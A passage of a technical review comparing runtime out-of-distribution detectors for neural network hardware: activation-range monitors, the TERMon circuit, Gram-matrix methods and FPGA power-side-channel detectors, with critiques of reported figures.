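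Accepting near matches also makes the sets much larger. With 84 neurons, a single pattern has 98,854 others within distance 3. Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, which tests one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same outcome. A check takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. But the diagram's size depends on how many branches merge, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

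Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, but Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes when they tried to build this kind of monitor for an 84-neuron layer. Decision diagrams also suit circuits poorly because each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

### Boxes and Gaussian ranges

Henzinger and colleagues replaced the patterns with ranges. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every monitored neuron over the training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In their example, five training inputs of one class give a two-neuron layer the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new input with the values (0.03, 0.35) would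 pass, while (0.30, 0.35) would raise an alarm.

A box stores two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are. For an 84-neuron layer and 43 classes of traffic sign, one box per class takes 7,224 numbers. A check takes two comparisons per neuron, and a circuit could make them all at once. Even on a laptop, checking 10,000 digit images against boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, while the on/off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer.

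If a class's activations form separate groups, a single box around them all includes the empty space between them, so Henzinger and colleagues sort the activations into clusters and draw a box around each. One odd training image can also stretch a box. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues avoid this in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* by allowing each neuron a range of two standard deviations either side of its class average. If the values follow a bell curve, this range covers about 95% of them.

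With such ranges, most familiar inputs have a few neurons out of range. If 84 neurons varied independently, all of them would be in range only about 1.3% of the time. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and flags the input if there are too few. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that uses only neurons whose values are always positive or always negative for a class, so each neuron needs one bound instead of two.

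| Monitor | Stored for each class | Condition for accepting an input |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | A set of patterns with one bit per neuron | The pattern is in the set or close to one that is |
| Boxes | Two numbers per neuron for each box | Every neuron is in range for at least one box |
| Gaussian ranges | Two numbers per neuron | Enough neurons are in range |

In a test on handwritten digits, Hashemi and colleagues detected 73.5% of unfamiliar digits by monitoring a late layer, 44.6% by monitoring an earlier one, and 80.0% by monitoring four layers together. They report false-alarm rates of 6% to 10% for these settings, but they calculate them as a share of flagged inputs, not of familiar inputs, so the rates are hard to compare with other results.

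OOD images were harder to detect when the networks classified photographs. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (2024), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues combined Gaussian ranges with clusters and set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified images raised an alarm. For the detection rates, they counted only OOD images that the network misclassified. On a CIFAR-10 network, the monitor detected 39% of traffic signs and 20% of CIFAR-100 images. On a traffic-sign network, it detected 75% of CIFAR-10 images and 97% of signs with altered contrast. Monitoring only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 network's neurons made little difference in most tests, although detection of CIFAR-100 images fell to 12%.

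### How TERMon turns ranges into a bit pattern

Sateesan and Dushku put the box idea into a circuit. TERMon checks eight summary numbers instead of individual neurons:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean activation and the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer
- the highest activation in the first fully connected layer
- the highest softmax probability, its lead over the second-highest, and the entropy

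Only three of these features describe hidden activity. The first five take little computation, because a circuit can update a running sum, a counter or a stored maximum as the values arrive.

Before deployment, Sateesan and Dushku ran 50,000 training images through the network and grouped them by predicted class. For each class and feature, they chose a trusted range that excludes the lowest and highest 0.0625% of values. Across both ends of all eight features, the excluded percentages add up to a false-alarm budget of 1%. Each class has about 5,000 images, so only about three lie beyond each bound, and each bound's exact position depends on very few examples.

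For example, suppose the circuit checks a feature that takes whole-number values, and there are only two classes. The trusted range is 20 to 50 for cats and 40 to 90 for trucks.

1. **Thresholds.** The circuit stores each lower bound minus one and each upper bound. In order, the thresholds are 19, 39, 50 and 90.
2. **Code.** One comparator per threshold outputs 1 if the value is higher. A value of 60 gives 1110. The ones always come first, like the column in a thermometer, so engineers call this a thermometer code.
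3. **Patterns.** Every value from 20 to 50 is above 19 and not above 50 or 90, but it may or may not be above 39. The cat pattern is therefore 1, either, 0, 0. By the same reasoning, the truck pattern is 1, 1, either, 0.
4. **Storage.** A register bit cannot hold "either", so each pattern takes two words. V holds the expected bits, and M has a 1 wherever the bit matters. Cats have V = 1000 and M = 1011, and trucks have V = 1100 and M = 1101.
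5. **Match.** The code fp matches a class if (fp XOR V) AND M = 0. The XOR marks every bit that differs from V, and the AND removes the bits that don't matter.

For the value 60 and the cat pattern, 1110 XOR 1000 is 0110, and 0110 AND 1011 is 0010. The result isn't zero, so 60 is outside the cat range. For the truck pattern, 1110 XOR 1100 is 0010, and 0010 AND 1101 is 0000, so 60 matches.

| Value | Code | Cat | Truck |
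|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1000 | Match | No match |
| 45 | 1100 | Match | Match |
| 60 | 1110 | No match | Match |
| 95 | 1111 | No match | No match |

TERMon flags the value 60 if the network predicts "cat" but accepts it if the prediction is "truck". With a single range of 20 to 90 for both classes, it would accept 60 either way. In a test on images that one attack method had altered to fool the network, TERMon flagged 16.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 4.1% for a version with one set of ranges for all classes.

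The real circuit handles ten classes and therefore uses 20 thresholds per feature. The eight codes form a 160-bit fingerprint, which the circuit compares with all ten class patterns at once before selecting the result for the predicted class. It raises the flag if any feature is out of range. The encoding loses no accuracy, and in every test the circuit's logic gave the same decision as comparing the original numbers with their bounds.

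### What the circuit costs and what it leaves out

TERMon uses 3,733 lookup tables, of which the monitor alone needs 2,335 and the interface with the processor's bus uses more than a third. It also uses 6,121 one-bit registers, but no memory blocks or DSP blocks. The chip's estimated power is 151 milliwatts, of which 47 come from switching activity.

These figures and the two-cycle decision time exclude feature extraction, which still runs on the board's processor. Three of the features depend on the network's output, so TERMon cannot finish its check before the network finishes. A version with only the first five features could sometimes warn earlier, because it could raise the flag without waiting for the predicted class if the features matched none of the ten patterns.

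Matching all classes in parallel takes storage that grows faster than the number of classes, because both the number of patterns and the length of each pattern increase. Ten classes take 5,760 bits. The same layout would need about 70,000 bits for 43 traffic signs and 32 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A simpler circuit could wait for the predicted class, fetch its 16 bounds and compare the eight features with them directly. It would make the same decisions with 16 comparators instead of 160, and would need only 256,000 bits for 1,000 classes. Sateesan and Dushku do not report the hardware resources such a circuit would need.

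### What TERMon detects

At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, TERMon detected 13.6% of the house-number images in the SVHN dataset. Sateesan and Dushku also tested 15 kinds of image corruption. At the highest severity, TERMon detected 76.2% of images with altered contrast, 15.3% with fog, 5.7% with changed brightness, 5.1% with impulse noise and 4.1% with snow. It detected less than 2.3% of images with each of the other ten kinds, hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

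The contrast result depends little on the network's internal activity. Changing the contrast changes the spread of the pixel values, and the input's standard deviation alone detected 82.4% of these images at a 1% false-alarm rate. A circuit that measured only that feature would do better than one that used all eight features, and it would not need access to the network.

TERMon was much better at detecting corrupted weights that damaged the network's accuracy. Combining flags over several inputs helps it detect lasting faults of this kind. Sateesan and Dushku say that detection is unreliable for single OOD inputs.

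### Are the features or the decision rule at fault?

To find the cause of the weak results, Sateesan and Dushku gave the same eight features to a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input lies from the average of its predicted class, accounting for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It detected only 4.9% of the house numbers. They then added the average activation of all 224 channels in the three convolutional layers, making 232 features, and detection rose only to 5.4%. They conclude that the features carry too little information, since some ordinary photographs produce values similar to those of house numbers.

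The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. With identical features, TERMon's separate range checks detected nearly three times as many house numbers as the Mahalanobis detector, so the decision rule matters. Sateesan and Dushku tested the 232 features only with the weaker Mahalanobis detector, which also performs poorly with large feature sets. In a test with corrupted weights, its detection rate was 66.4% with the original eight features and 1.3% with 128 channel averages. The 5.4% figure therefore shows that a Mahalanobis detector made little use of the channel averages here, but range checks might have used them better.

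Results from another monitor make this more plausible. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) compared two rules on the same channel statistics from a larger CIFAR-10 network, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first rule measured how far each statistic fell outside its range for the class, and it detected 97.8% of house-number images. The second measured each statistic's distance from the class average, scaled by the variance, and detected 70.7%. One reason they give is that the statistics do not follow a bell curve, so the second rule also gives high scores to familiar images.

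### Designs that failed

Sateesan and Dushku tried several other designs before settling on TERMon, and the failures are useful to anyone planning a similar circuit.

The first design turned the features into a 24-bit fingerprint by random projection, a method that gives similar sets of numbers similar bits. The projection keeps the relative pattern of the features but discards their size, which often changes with unfamiliar inputs. This detector did worse than guessing, flagging 0.27% of house numbers and 0.71% of familiar images.

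The second design learned the 24-bit code from data and accepted any fingerprint within a set Hamming distance of any of five typical ones. The distance had to be 10 bits, because a smaller one rejected too many familiar images. But 27.1% of all possible 24-bit fingerprints lie within 10 bits of any given one, and using five made the accepted region even larger. Cheng and colleagues could use Hamming distance because they stored many patterns and allowed only two or three differences.

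Summing the deviations of all the features also worked badly, because seven normal features can hide one that is far out of range. The standard deviation alone detected 82.4% of the contrast-altered images, while the Mahalanobis detector caught 27.6% and a summed Hamming distance caught 0.1%.

The last failure came from threshold placement. An early version had 15 thresholds per feature, which divided the training values into 16 equal groups. The lowest was at the 6.25th percentile and the highest at the 93.75th, while the trusted range ran from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th. Every threshold was inside the range, so every bit became "either" and the monitor accepted everything. It would have taken about 1,600 equal groups to reach the lower bound. Evenly spaced thresholds did little better, because rounding the bounds outwards made the ranges too wide. TERMon avoids both problems by using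 the bounds as thresholds.

### Do richer monitors do better?

Sateesan and Dushku tested one network with about 600,000 parameters and 84% accuracy. They limit their OOD conclusion to that model and the features they used, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Other monitors can detect much more from internal activity.

Sastry and Oore use Gram matrices, which measure how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places. They multiply the two channels point by point and add up the products. They repeat this with the activations raised to powers of up to 10, which gives the strongest activations more weight. For each class, they store the lowest and highest value of every result. A new input's score is how far its results fall outside these ranges in total, with each layer scaled by its typical deviation on familiar images.

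On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this method detected 97.6% of house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 50.5% for the softmax score. The pairs mattered little in this test, since the 97.8% in the comparison of decision rules came from multiplying each channel only by itself, which is far easier to do in a circuit. On CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, the full method detected 32.9%, no better than the softmax score's 33.3%.

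Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, report even higher detection. They multiply each weight in a layer by its input, make a histogram of the sizes of the products, and compare it with the average histogram for the predicted class. On an ImageNet network, this missed 0.03% of OOD images on average. However, they tuned the cut-off for ignoring tiny products to improve OOD accuracy, and a designer who doesn't know the future inputs can't do that. On a small network trained on eight CIFAR-10 classes, the method missed 82% of images from the other two classes, although it used only the last layer in that test.

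| Monitor | Training data and network | OOD images | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sateesan and Dushku | CIFAR-10, small | House numbers | 1% | 13.6% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, with clusters | CIFAR-10, ten layers | Traffic signs | 10% | 39% |
| Sastry and Oore | CIFAR-10, ResNet | House numbers | 5% | 97.6% |
| Sastry and Oore | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 5% | 32.9% |
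| Mondal and Sundaramoorthi | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Four photo collections | 5% | 99.97% |
| Mondal and Sundaramoorthi | Eight CIFAR-10 classes, small | The other two classes | 5% | 17.8% |

The high detection rates come from larger networks tested on clearly different images. The house numbers used to test TERMon are also clearly different from its training data, so the likely causes of its poor result are the small network, the few features and the strict threshold. The results in the table aren't enough to separate these causes. Running range checks on every channel of TERMon's network, at a 1% false-alarm rate, would help a lot, but none of these studies did this.

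Changing the threshold alone can greatly affect how much a monitor detects. In *Vmem-φ*, Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a camera system and tested it on footage with parts of the image blanked out. It detected all the affected footage at a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, but only 0.8% of it at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Sastry and Oore's 97.6% could therefore fall slightly or sharply at TERMon's stricter setting.

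The best layers to monitor also differed between studies. Hashemi and colleagues got their best single-layer results near the output, while Sastry and Oore found early layers much more informative. The test images probably explain this difference. Unfamiliar digits have the same style as familiar ones and differ only in shape, which later layers represent better. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in texture and colour, which early layers detect. If this explanation is right, a circuit could detect a change in style or image quality early in inference, but could detect a new kind of object only after the later layers had run.

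### Making a richer monitor small enough

Sastry and Oore's method would need simplifying for a chip. Storage is manageable if each channel is multiplied only by itself, since the ranges for TERMon's 224 convolutional channels, ten powers and ten classes would take about 90 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The powers are a bigger problem, because the highest activation in their network was 6.5, and raising it to the tenth power and squaring the result gives a number that needs 55 bits.

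A circuit may be able to track each channel's highest activation instead of computing the powers. Sastry and Oore take a root at the end to undo the scaling, and as the power increases, the result for a single channel approaches the square of its highest activation. Tracking that maximum takes only one comparator and one register per channel.

*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector based on channel maxima. For each channel, the detector computes a p-value for how rare the maximum is among training images of the predicted class. It then combines the p-values within each layer using the Simes test, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m/2 and so on, and takes the lowest result. With p-values of 0.004, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 0.016, so a single abnormal channel is enough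 to make the combined value low. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, would give 0.054 if the channels were independent. The detector uses Fisher's test only to combine layers, where moderate changes in several layers should count.

This approach matched or beat the best earlier methods on a standard benchmark, and its score was 35 times faster to compute. Using only a sample of the channels cut the computation by another factor of ten and reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Haroush and colleagues also found that using many layers instead of one improved detection by 50% on average. A circuit could store the distributions needed for the p-values as short tables.

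Rana and colleagues took measurements on real microcontrollers. Their system uses a spiking network, in which each neuron accumulates its input and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The monitor reads these running totals and calculates how they vary over time and across the image. The full version uses 704 channels, and the reduced version uses 16. With scores averaged over 64 frames (3.2 seconds), the mean AUROC for six severe sensor faults was 0.88 for the full version and 0.83 for the reduced one.

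The reduced version took 11 to 19 milliseconds per frame on four boards with floating-point hardware, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames. A fifth board, which lacked such hardware, took 247 milliseconds. Rana and colleagues did not include the time to run the network or collect the running totals.

Collecting and condensing the data may be most of the work. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), the monitor is a small neural network that takes 15 milliseconds per image, 13 of them to extract features. The closest evidence for a circuit comes from the on-chip monitoring in *BARE-AI*, which is estimated to add 9% to 12% to the time and about 2.5% to the energy of each inference, whereas TERMon's two-cycle decision adds almost no overhead.

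## Can changes in a chip's power draw reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A circuit that monitors a network's activity directly needs access to the network's internal signals, which a designer may not have if another company supplied the accelerator. The chip's power draw reflects the same activity less directly. Different inputs make different transistors switch, switching draws current, and a sensor elsewhere on the chip can register the effect. Meyers and colleagues used this effect to build an OOD detector on an FPGA without changing the network or its accelerator.

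### How an input changes the supply voltage

A digital circuit draws extra power when its bits change. A bit that flips between 0 and 1 takes a pulse of current, while one that keeps its value takes very little. In a doctoral thesis, Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, uses this fact to estimate how much power a one-bit network draws for an input x. If every bit starts at 0, the estimate is

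P(x) = Σ (‖Wx‖₁ + ‖φ(Wx)‖₁)

The sum runs over the layers. In each layer, W holds the weights, x is the layer's input, φ is the activation function, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The first term measures the size of the weighted sums, and the second counts the active neurons.

For example, a layer might have two neurons with the weights (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). The input (1, 1, 0) produces the sums 2 and 0 and activates one neuron, so the power estimate is 3. The input (0, 1, 0) produces the sums 1 and 1 and activates both, so the estimate is 4. The second input has fewer bright pixels but draws more power, because power depends on how the input fits the weights as well as on its brightness.

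When many bits flip at once, the supply voltage dips for a few nanoseconds. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so signals take longer to cross the chip. Ordinary FPGA logic can measure this delay, although it cannot measure voltage directly.

The sensor that Meyers and colleagues use comes from research on stealing encryption keys. Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović (2023), in *RDS*, call it a routing delay sensor because it measures the delay along the FPGA's own wiring. It sends a clock edge, a change from 0 to 1, along many separate paths with slightly different delays, each ending in a one-bit register. At a fixed moment, every register records a 1 if the edge has arrived and a 0 if it has not. Higher chip activity lowers the voltage, which delays the edge, so fewer registers record a 1.

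The sensor works only if the edge reaches the registers at about the moment they record. Calibration software adjusts an extra delay in front of the paths until the edge arrives just in time for nearly all the registers to record a 1. A small voltage drop then changes many of the recorded bits. In a test beside an encryption circuit, 47 of the sensor's 128 bits changed during operation, compared with 11 in an older design that passes the edge along a chain.

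### From bits to a flag

The sensors start when the network begins to process an input, and stop after a set number of clock cycles. They run at 200 MHz and the accelerator at 50 MHz, so each sensor takes four readings per accelerator cycle. The detector then works in four steps:

1. **Count.** For each reading, a circuit counts the ones from each sensor.
2. **Average.** It averages the counts over all the sensors, in the same clock cycle as the counting.
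3. **Score.** It reduces the series of averages, called a trace, to one number, such as the minimum or the sum.
4. **Compare.** It compares the score with a stored threshold and raises the flag if the score is higher.

Here is an example with two eight-bit sensors and three readings:

| Reading | Sensor A | Sensor B | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11111110 | 11111101 | 7 |
| 2 | 11011000 | 10110000 | 3.5 |
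| 3 | 11111010 | 11011100 | 5.5 |

The minimum is 3.5 and the sum is 16. A detector that uses the minimum with a threshold of 4 would accept this input and flag one whose lowest average was 5.

More switching leaves fewer ones, so a high minimum means an unusually shallow voltage drop. Meyers and colleagues publish a rule that flags high scores. A designer who expects unfamiliar inputs to cause deeper drops would have to flag low scores instead. The circuit needs two thresholds to catch both unusually shallow and unusually deep drops.

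For harder cases, the circuit can divide the trace into sections, compare each section with its own threshold, and take a majority vote. The arithmetic is simple enough that fixed-point numbers give the same results as floating point, since the counts are whole numbers and only the averages have fractions. This avoids the problems that ten-bit arithmetic causes for softmax and entropy.

One passage in the paper lists the accelerator's predicted class among the data the method needs. The circuit as described does not use the predicted class, and a detector that used it could not finish before the network does.

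### The test on three networks

Meyers and colleagues built their accelerators with FINN, an open-source tool from the chip maker Xilinx that turns a quantised network into an FPGA circuit with separate hardware for each layer. They ran them on a ZCU104, a development board that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. The three networks are the one-bit classifiers on which they also tested the output scores:

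- The digit classifier's detector uses the minimum of the trace, because the first layer causes the deepest voltage drop.
- The traffic-sign classifier has six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with an accuracy of 98.06%. Its detector uses the sum.
- The CIFAR-10 classifier has the same kind of layers but an accuracy of only 84.61%. Its detector uses nine thresholds and gives a result about three quarters of the way through the computation.

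For the digit classifier, each OOD set had 10,000 images. The corrupted digits covered eight kinds of corruption, including rotation and added lines. For the traffic-sign classifier, the researchers cut each set to 3,870 images to match the number of familiar images. They repeated the experiments 20 times and found no significant variation.

The table compares the power-based detector with the floating-point softmax score. Meyers and colleagues prefer to compare it with fixed-point scores, but some of those scores appear to be reversed, which makes the power-based detector look better than it is.

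| Network | OOD images | FPR-95, power | FPR-95, softmax | AUROC, power | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Digits | Corrupted digits | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Digits | Grey photographs | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Digits | Random noise | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
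| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | Random noise | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Power has a lower FPR-95 than softmax in ten of the twelve tests, sometimes by a wide margin. The traffic-sign detector, for example, misses 13% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, a quarter of what softmax misses. Power does worse in two tests, both on the CIFAR-10 network, where it misses 68% of house numbers against 58% for softmax, and 78% of traffic signs against 50%.

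Power has the better AUROC in only seven tests and the worse AUROC in five. In three of those five, it still has the better FPR-95. This can happen when some OOD inputs have scores far outside the familiar range, where a strict threshold catches them, while the rest have scores in the middle of that range, where no threshold can separate them from familiar inputs.

Three of the ten wins are on random noise, which is the easiest test and the least like real camera images. The corrupted digits are at the other extreme, and the detector misses two thirds of them. That is better than softmax, but would be of little use for detecting a dirty lens.

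In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, a summary of the doctoral research, Meyers describes the power-based method as outperforming the best existing OOD detectors for quantised networks. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the method was compared with five scores that use the network's output, but with no monitor of its internal activity. It also did worse than softmax on two of the twelve sets.

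The choice of score could also have inflated the results. Meyers and colleagues use a different rule for each network and do not report how the other rules performed on it. They describe the thresholds as learned from familiar data, but also say that they analysed traces from both familiar and OOD inputs when setting them. FPR-95 sets a single threshold using familiar inputs alone, so OOD data would not influence that threshold. But if the researchers picked the minimum, the sum or the nine-part vote because it worked best on the test sets, the detector would probably do worse on new kinds of input. The nine-part vote's FPR-95 is also uncertain because it depends on how all nine thresholds move together, which the paper does not explain.

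### Why does it fail on some images?

Meyers and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network does worse because it is less accurate, which would make its power profile for familiar images less distinct. Three networks are too few to test this. With noise excluded, the digit and traffic-sign detectors each miss an average of 37% of OOD images, although the traffic-sign network is five percentage points more accurate.

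Another possible cause is the variety of the familiar images. The traffic-sign detector flags 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the CIFAR-10 detector flags only 22% of traffic signs. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary widely in brightness and texture, so they probably cause a wide range of switching. If traffic signs cause switching within a narrower part of that range, the CIFAR-10 detector will accept them, but the traffic-sign detector will reject many photographs. The two networks also have different weights and scores, so this comparison is only suggestive. Plotting the scores of both kinds of image on each network would show whether this explanation is right.

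The limitation underlying both explanations is that the sensors measure how much activity there is, but not which neurons cause it. Two very different images produce the same readings if they flip the same number of bits at the same times.

The timing of the activity holds some information that the minimum and the sum discard. Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori described the first version of the method in a two-page paper from 2024. It used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, on the power traces. An autoencoder trained on familiar traces should rebuild an unusual trace badly, so the error can serve as the OOD score. In principle, it can detect a trace whose minimum and sum are normal but whose shape is not. However, the autoencoder needs many multiplications, unlike finding a minimum, which requires none.

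The 2025 paper does not compare the two versions, so we don't know how much worse the simpler circuit is at detection. Meyers later built a fault detector that applies a separate learned threshold and weight to each section of the trace and fits in about 60 lookup tables. The same circuit could be trained for OOD detection as a compromise between the two versions.

### A small circuit with a large power draw

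The detector takes very little space on the chip, but the sensors use a lot of power. Meyers and colleagues report these figures:

| Part | Lookup tables | Registers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 97,508 | 123,001 | 0.929 W |
| Sensors | 2,136 | 1,404 | 0.275 W |
| Detector | 60 | 37 | 0.014 W |

Together, the sensors and the detector add 2.3% to the accelerator's lookup tables, 1.2% to its registers and 31% to its power draw. Meyers and colleagues report a power overhead of less than 24%, which is correct as a share of the total for the accelerator, sensors and detector (0.289 of 1.218 watts). But a designer deciding whether to add the detector needs the 31% figure, which is the increase over the accelerator alone. Meyers and colleagues also report a hardware overhead of 0.2% of the accelerator's hardware, which matches neither the 2.3% for the sensors and detector nor the 0.06%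 for the detector alone.

The 60 lookup tables probably don't include the circuits that count the ones. Spielmann and colleagues' basic 128-bit sensor needs only 32 lookup tables, all for calibration, so counting logic likely makes up much of the 2,136 listed for the sensors.

The sensors account for 95% of the added power, so most savings would have to come from them. Meyers and colleagues attribute part of the sensors' consumption to the high clock speed. Using fewer sensors would help, and Meyers says that one is enough for the fault detector, which was also tested with several. The digit detector's sensors could also be switched off long before the network finishes, because the detector needs only the voltage drop from the first layer. Neither saving has been measured for OOD detection.

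### The previous input affects the score

The accelerator does not clear its registers between inputs, so the number of bits that flip depends on the previous input as well as the current one. Meyers and colleagues set their thresholds using familiar inputs that followed other familiar inputs, and they describe detection as catching an OOD input that follows a familiar one. They report no tests with several OOD inputs in a row.

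A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose eight bits in the accelerator take these values over five inputs, and the detector flags any input that flips more than four of them:

| Input | Kind | Bits | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 11110000 | – | – |
| 2 | Familiar | 11010010 | 2 | Accepted |
| 3 | OOD | 00001111 | 6 | Flagged |
| 4 | OOD | 00101101 | 2 | Missed |
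| 5 | Familiar | 11010000 | 7 | False alarm |

The detector responds to the change from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, then treats the unfamiliar ones as normal because they resemble one another. When familiar inputs return, it raises a false alarm. In practice, OOD inputs often come in long runs. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would record 18,000 frames in ten minutes of fog, and a detector like this might flag only the first.

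The effect may be weaker in a real accelerator. FINN usually saves space by making one circuit compute several neurons in turn, a technique called folding. Many of the flips then come from successive steps within the same input, and the previous input matters mainly at the start. But the digit detector measures at the start, since it relies on the voltage drop from the first layer. The sum used for traffic signs covers more of the computation, so it might be less affected. An easy test would be to show the network OOD inputs in pairs and compare the detection rates for the first and second inputs.

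Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so processing them in sequence should flip fewer bits, and draw less power, than processing unrelated images from a test set. A threshold set on unrelated images could then be wrong for a camera. A detector that flags low power could raise false alarms on familiar frames, while one that flags high power could miss unfamiliar frames. Designers should therefore set the threshold using recordings in their original order.

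There are several possible remedies, each with a drawback:

- **A fixed input between real ones.** In separate work on identifying stolen networks, Meyers ran an input with a very low estimated power draw before each measurement, to return as many bits as possible to 0. Every measurement then starts from nearly the same state, but the accelerator has to run twice as many inferences.
- **A hardware reset.** Clearing the registers directly would be faster, but it means modifying the accelerator, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't require this.
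- **A fixed input only after an alarm.** The device could run a stored familiar image before each new input until the alarms stop. This costs nothing in normal operation, but if the detector misses the first OOD input, the next one again follows an unfamiliar input.
- **An alarm that stays on.** The device could treat one flag as the start of unfamiliar conditions and the next as the end. A single miss or false alarm would leave it in the wrong state, and misses are common.

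Running the accelerator at full speed could make the measurements even less clear. Because each layer has its own hardware, a new image can enter the first layer while the previous one is still in the later layers, and the sensors would register both at once. Meyers and colleagues do not report a test at full speed.

### Heat, age and differences between chips

A delay sensor responds to anything that changes delay, including temperature. Spielmann and colleagues tested their sensor by using it to extract an encryption key. When they heated the chip from 33°C to 70°C during the recording, 70,000 traces greatly narrowed the possible keys but were not enough to recover the whole key. When they cooled the chip by about 47°C, the attack needed 10,000 to 15,000 more traces. At steady temperatures between 40°C and 60°C, the attack always succeeded but needed more traces as the temperature rose.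 The sensor stayed calibrated in all of these tests.

This is more encouraging for an attacker than for a detector. The attacker looks for a correlation between the readings and a prediction, and adding a constant to every reading doesn't change a correlation. The OOD detector compares its score with a fixed threshold, so the same shift would change how many inputs it flags. For example, if scores for familiar inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate, an upward shift of one standard deviation raises that rate to 26%. A downward shift of the same size lowers it to 0.4% but makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

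Other experiments in the thesis suggest that such shifts occur but can be managed. In one, Meyers measured the power two boards drew while processing inputs designed to identify stolen networks, and tested one of the boards at 0°C, 20°C and 45°C. At room temperature, nearly every input produced high or low power as predicted. The share fell to 91% for one image classifier at 0°C and to 95% for another at 45°C, which Meyers attributes to temperature offsets in the traces. In another experiment, Meyers used power traces from one board at room temperature to train a program to recognise how much folding an accelerator used. The program was still at least 93% accurate on a second board between 0°C and 70°C.

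Both tasks are easier than OOD detection. The first used inputs designed to draw as much or as little power as possible, and averaged 20 runs of each. The second distinguished designs whose traces differ greatly in size and length. An OOD detector gets only one run of each input, and the differences it looks for may be small. Meyers and colleagues did not test their detector at different temperatures or on a second board.

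Ageing should have a similar effect to heat, because transistors slow down over the years. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure it.

Differences between chips are easier to handle, because the thresholds are in writable memory. Each device could run familiar inputs when it is installed and store its own thresholds. It would have to repeat this whenever it recalibrated its sensors, since Spielmann and colleagues found that separate calibrations give readings with different offsets. Rebuilding the FPGA design would also require new thresholds, because the sensor's wires may take different paths and any change in folding alters the whole trace.

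A device could correct for gradual drift by periodically running a stored reference image and adjusting the threshold by the change in the image's score. A single image would reveal a shift that affects all readings equally, but detecting a loss of sensitivity as well would require two images, one with high power draw and one with low.

### Other circuits on the same chip

Everything on an FPGA shares the same power supply, so the sensors also pick up activity from circuits unrelated to the network. In the experiment by Meyers and colleagues, the FPGA held the accelerator, the sensors, the detector, and control and debugging logic. A real product might also process video or handle communications on the same chip. Spielmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which sensors on an FPGA even picked up the activity of a processor in the same package.

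If activity in the chip's other circuits is constant, setting the thresholds with all the circuits running would account for it. Intermittent activity is harder to handle, because a burst from a video encoder could look like an unusual input or hide one. Averaging the readings of several sensors reduces noise that differs between sensors, but not a voltage drop that affects the whole chip.

Placing the sensors close to the accelerator should help. Spielmann and colleagues kept the encryption circuit in a fixed position and needed an average of 26,300 traces to recover the key when the sensor was in the nearest of four regions, and 66,800 when it was in the farthest. These averages include the older type of sensor. The same experiments also show that voltage sensors are a security risk, because they can leak private inputs to anyone able to read their measurements.

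## When is a separate detection model worth running beside the network?

Like a voltage sensor, a separate detection model leaves the main network unchanged, but it examines the input itself, while the sensor measures only how much activity the input causes. The model learns the regularities of familiar inputs in advance, then scores each new input by how poorly it fits them. It can start as soon as the input arrives, it is unaffected by one-bit activations in the main network, and it works with networks that have no class scores, such as one that outputs a steering angle. However, it requires a second computation for every input.

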